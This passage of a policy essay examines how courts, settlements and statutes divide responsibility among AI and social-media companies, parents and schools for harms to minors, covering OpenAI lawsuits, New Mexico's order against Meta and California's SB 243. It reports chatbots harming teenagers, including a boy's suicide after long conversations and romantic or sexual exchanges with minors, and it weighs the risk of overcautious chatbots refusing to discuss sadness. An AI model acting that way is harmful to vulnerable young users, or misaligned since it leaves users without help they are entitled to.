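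The case does not appear to have reached a verdict by early December 2026, and many others have followed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October alone. California has coordinated many of the earlier private suits in one proceeding. One of the new private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy organisation that filed it.

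Eight of the October complaints came from state attorneys general, and Florida had sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, many of them to parents. They cite, among other things, the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app. A case about misleading statements is usually easier to prove than one about a death, because the state doesn't have to show why a particular child died. Misleading statements also affect family oversight directly, since a parent who reads that an app suits 13-year-olds has less reason to check on a child who uses it.

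### The Los Angeles verdict

At the trial of KGM's case against Meta and YouTube, jurors heard arguments about a parent's role. Meta argued that her mental health problems came from a troubled home life, not from Instagram. Her lawyers responded by citing her mother's failed attempt to use parental controls and Project MYST, Meta's unpublished survey on supervision.

The jury found both companies negligent and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It awarded KGM $6 million, half of it as punishment. California law requires only that a company's conduct be a substantial factor in the harm, so the jurors could have believed everything Meta said about her family and still found against the company. The verdict concerned only one young woman, and both companies rejected it.

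### New Mexico's order against Meta

Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico addressed the same argument in writing. After a jury had imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for misleading young users, he ruled on 6 August 2026 that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a fund to repair the harm.

Meta argued that many things shape a teenager's mental health, including family and neighbourhood. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) accepted this but held that it did not excuse the company. The judge applied the "eggshell plaintiff" rule from injury law, which requires someone who injures an unusually fragile person to pay for the full injury. If other courts follow him, a company won't be able to reduce its responsibility by showing that a child had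 a difficult home.

Schools appeared in the case as victims rather than as overseers who had failed. An assistant principal from Albuquerque testified that schools could not effectively police pupils' use of Instagram, and a former elementary school principal described spending the school day "fighting with Instagram" when she should have been supervising lunch. Yet the judge set aside $420 million of the fund for treatment and only $33 million, about 6%, for awareness and prevention, which includes training for teachers and carers.

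Meta spent much of the case describing how teenagers get round its safety tools, then expressed surprise that they did not use its AI chatbots as instructed. The judge wrote that mischievous or malicious use was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected", and ordered Meta to prevent under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexual exchanges with its chatbots. Under the order, adults there may not use the chatbots to simulate such exchanges with a minor. A New Mexico trial judge's ruling doesn't bind a California court, but his statement about foreseeable misuse should be very useful to the Raines' lawyers.

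For many other risks, the judge chose protective defaults that only a parent can change. Teenagers' accounts, for example, must be private unless a parent or guardian agrees otherwise.

He refused to regulate recommendation algorithms or appoint an independent safety monitor, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. He called age verification the key to making the platforms safe, but concluded that federal children's privacy law stopped him from ordering Meta to collect the necessary data from children. He also thought that imposing heavy age checks on only one company would send its users to its rivals, and that lawmakers should deal with the problem.

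Huamani and Schuettler (2026) point out in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline for its safety measures. Meta said it would appeal. The state's attorney general expects the appeal to take "months, if not years", Source NM reported, and the five-year compliance period pauses during the appeal if Meta posts a bond.

### What the settlements settled

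Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits from families in several states, including one by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Google was a defendant because it had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology. The terms are secret. A federal judge had let Garcia's case go ahead in 2025, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Because of the settlement, no jury decided how much responsibility belonged to the company and how much, if any, to the people around the boy.

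In an August settlement with 52 attorneys general, Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion and to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. Some accounts, including the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), give $18 billion because they add a separate agreement with Texas. About $5 billion depends on competitors such as TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

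According to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), teenagers will have a two-hour daily limit across the two apps, which they can turn off only with a parent's permission. The apps will also be blocked by default from midnight to 6 a.m., though direct messages are exempt from both limits. Most of the terms last ten years. The list of protections doesn't mention AI chatbots.

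Meta's teen social media settlement will let an independent auditor inspect the company's systems and raw data and report concerns to a committee of attorneys general. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, who welcomed the audits but expects that the states will have to keep the reports confidential. If so, parents will still be unable to tell whether the tools work. The settlement also leaves individuals and school districts free to continue their own suits.

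### What the law requires of each party

Statutes divide responsibilities in advance, and a few now cover chatbots directly. California's SB 243 requires suicide procedures and reminders for minors every three hours, and it lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Operators must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027, they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The public has never had this figure, though it won't show how many users needed a referral and didn't get one. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a procedure for suicidal users of any age, which matters for adults because nobody oversees them.

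Another California law, AB 316, took effect in January 2026. It stops anyone, including an employer, who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm on its own. Defendants can still argue that someone else, such as a user or a parent, shared the fault.

#### App stores and parental consent

Several American states want app stores to get parents' consent. Utah passed the first such law in 2025, and Texas followed with one requiring stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent each time a minor downloads an app. A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, days before it was due to take effect. He compared the law to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door and turn away any child without a parent's consent. Texas appealed the ruling.

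Meta supports such laws, arguing that teenagers use dozens of apps and that platforms can't protect them without reliable age data from app stores. It has a point, since a single check is easier for families than 40 separate ones. Meta would also benefit, because Apple and Google would do the checking and take the blame for mistakes.

Requiring parental consent to download an app would do little to reduce the risks of chatbots. A mother who approves ChatGPT for homework in September can't know what her daughter will discuss with it in March. Her daughter could also use the website, which app stores don't control.

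#### Schools and employers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on organisations that build AI and on those that use it in their work, which it calls "deployers". People who use AI for personal purposes aren't deployers, so the Act gives parents no duties.

Schools and employers have the most duties when their use of AI counts as high-risk, such as using software to mark pupils' work, watch for cheating in exams, screen job applicants or monitor staff. They must follow the maker's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them. A garden centre that answers emails with a chatbot would normally fall outside these rules.

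Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It has also required organisations to make sure that staff who use AI understand it well enough. The Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as marking and hiring. It also proposed replacing the staff training duty with encouragement from governments.

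Existing law can already hold organisations responsible for what their AI tells people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If a garden centre's AI agent promised refunds it shouldn't have, the owner probably couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the agent.

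### Should parents decide?

Technology companies often argue that families differ and that parents know their children best. Meta told Fortune (2026) in April that New Mexico's proposed mandates would "infringe on parental rights". Some parents' groups also oppose outright bans. The argument is strong, because one 14-year-old may be ready for a chatbot that another should not use, and a mother who has watched her son learn chemistry from ChatGPT has better evidence about him than any legislator does.

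But this is mainly an argument against rules that parents can't adjust. It doesn't justify leaving a protection off until a parent finds it. Four months after that complaint, Meta accepted a time limit that is on for every teenager unless a parent agrees to lift it. Parents keep the final decision, and families that don't make one still get the limit.

The table shows who has to act under some of the current arrangements.

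| Protection | Where it comes from | Who has to turn it on | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No romantic or sexual chats between minors and Meta's chatbots | New Mexico order | Nobody | Nobody |
| Private accounts for teenagers | New Mexico order | Nobody | A parent or guardian |
| Two-hour daily limit on Instagram and Facebook | Meta's settlement | Nobody | A parent |
| Feed without personalised recommendations | Meta's settlement | The teenager or a parent | The teenager, unless a parent has required it |
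| Safety notifications about ChatGPT | OpenAI's own design | A parent and the teenager, by linking accounts | Either of them |

Chatbot makers could use the first three rows as a model. Some limits seem right for every family, since it's hard to imagine a good reason for a parent to want a chatbot to flirt with a 13-year-old. Sensible families disagree about others, such as how frankly a chatbot should discuss sex or drugs, so a cautious default that parents can override suits those better.

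Parental overrides also have a drawback. Children will ask for them, often repeatedly, and British parents' willingness to help with age checks suggests that some parents will give in.

### Does optional oversight move the blame?

Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, thinks Meta's settlement puts too much emphasis on parental controls and too little on the design choices that make them necessary. Bansal and Hendrix quote her saying, "We shouldn't have to rely on parents policing their kids." Parental controls can give parents a responsibility without the means to meet it. The father of the girl with the Saturday job has no say in how the model answers, but if something went wrong, people would still ask why he hadn't linked the accounts.

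The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose ten million teenagers use a chatbot, and setting up its controls takes each family 79 minutes, the average that Parent Zone measured for older platforms. Parents would spend about 13 million hours in total, while the company could change the defaults for all the teenagers with a tiny fraction of that work. The same reasoning makes parents responsible for other jobs, because a father can take a phone out of a bedroom or notice that his child hasn't eaten dinner far more easily than OpenAI could.

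Companies can reply that too much liability would make them worse at helping. A firm that expects a lawsuit after every tragedy may stop its chatbot from discussing sadness at all, or shut out teenagers, some of whom would move to models with no safeguards. This is a serious objection to making companies pay whenever a user comes to harm, but not to making them pay for careless design, which is what the Raines allege. Character.AI did respond to lawsuits by withdrawing open-ended chat for minors, though that may have been the right decision.

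Optional tools also burden poorer and busier families most, and the institutions that might help are often short of money where those families live. The New Mexico judge found that most of the state's school districts could not offer mental health support to every student who needed it. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told Huamani and Schuettler there is ample evidence that more vulnerable children are more susceptible to the companies' design features.

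Enforcing limits can strain even a diligent parent's relationship with a child. Heather Statum, the mother of a 13-year-old in Albuquerque, told the same reporters that she doubted any of the companies' protections worked and that the subject caused "major problems between us", because her daughter finds her too strict. If the company set the limits, her daughter could at least blame the company instead. But Statum thinks the best approach is to teach children about the dangers, so her views only partly support the companies' critics.

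### Teenagers' privacy, and children who are unsafe at home

Children's-rights and civil-liberties writers object to the assumption, often shared by companies and their critics, that a parent should be watching. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child advised in 2021 that parents' monitoring of a child's digital activity should be proportionate and take account of the child's growing maturity, and that children should not need a parent's consent to use online counselling services. On that view, a law requiring a parent's approval for every app could keep a gay teenager with hostile parents from the one place he might get advice.

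People usually reply that a child in danger needs an adult's help more than she needs privacy. Most parents would agree, and this is a good reason to tell them if their daughter is suicidal, but not to send them her chat transcripts.

Alerting a parent doesn't protect a teenager if that parent is the one hurting her. Protective defaults don't solve this problem and can make it worse. Under the New Mexico order, a teenager whose parent won't agree to change a default can change it herself only by proving that she is legally emancipated, which few 15-year-olds are.

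Better arrangements exist outside technology. California lets children aged 12 and over consent to some counselling on their own, and the counsellor can leave the parents out if involving them would be inappropriate. A chatbot company could let a teenager name a second trusted adult when the accounts are linked, or have its reviewers look for signs of abuse at home before they write to a parent. Unlike a counsellor, though, the reviewers would have to judge from a few messages without talking to the child.

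The lawsuits give companies little reason to be careful about which parents they alert. A company that doesn't alert parents before a child's death can expect a case like the Raines'. But a child harmed because an alert reached her violent father is unlikely to sue, since a parent would usually have to bring the case for her.
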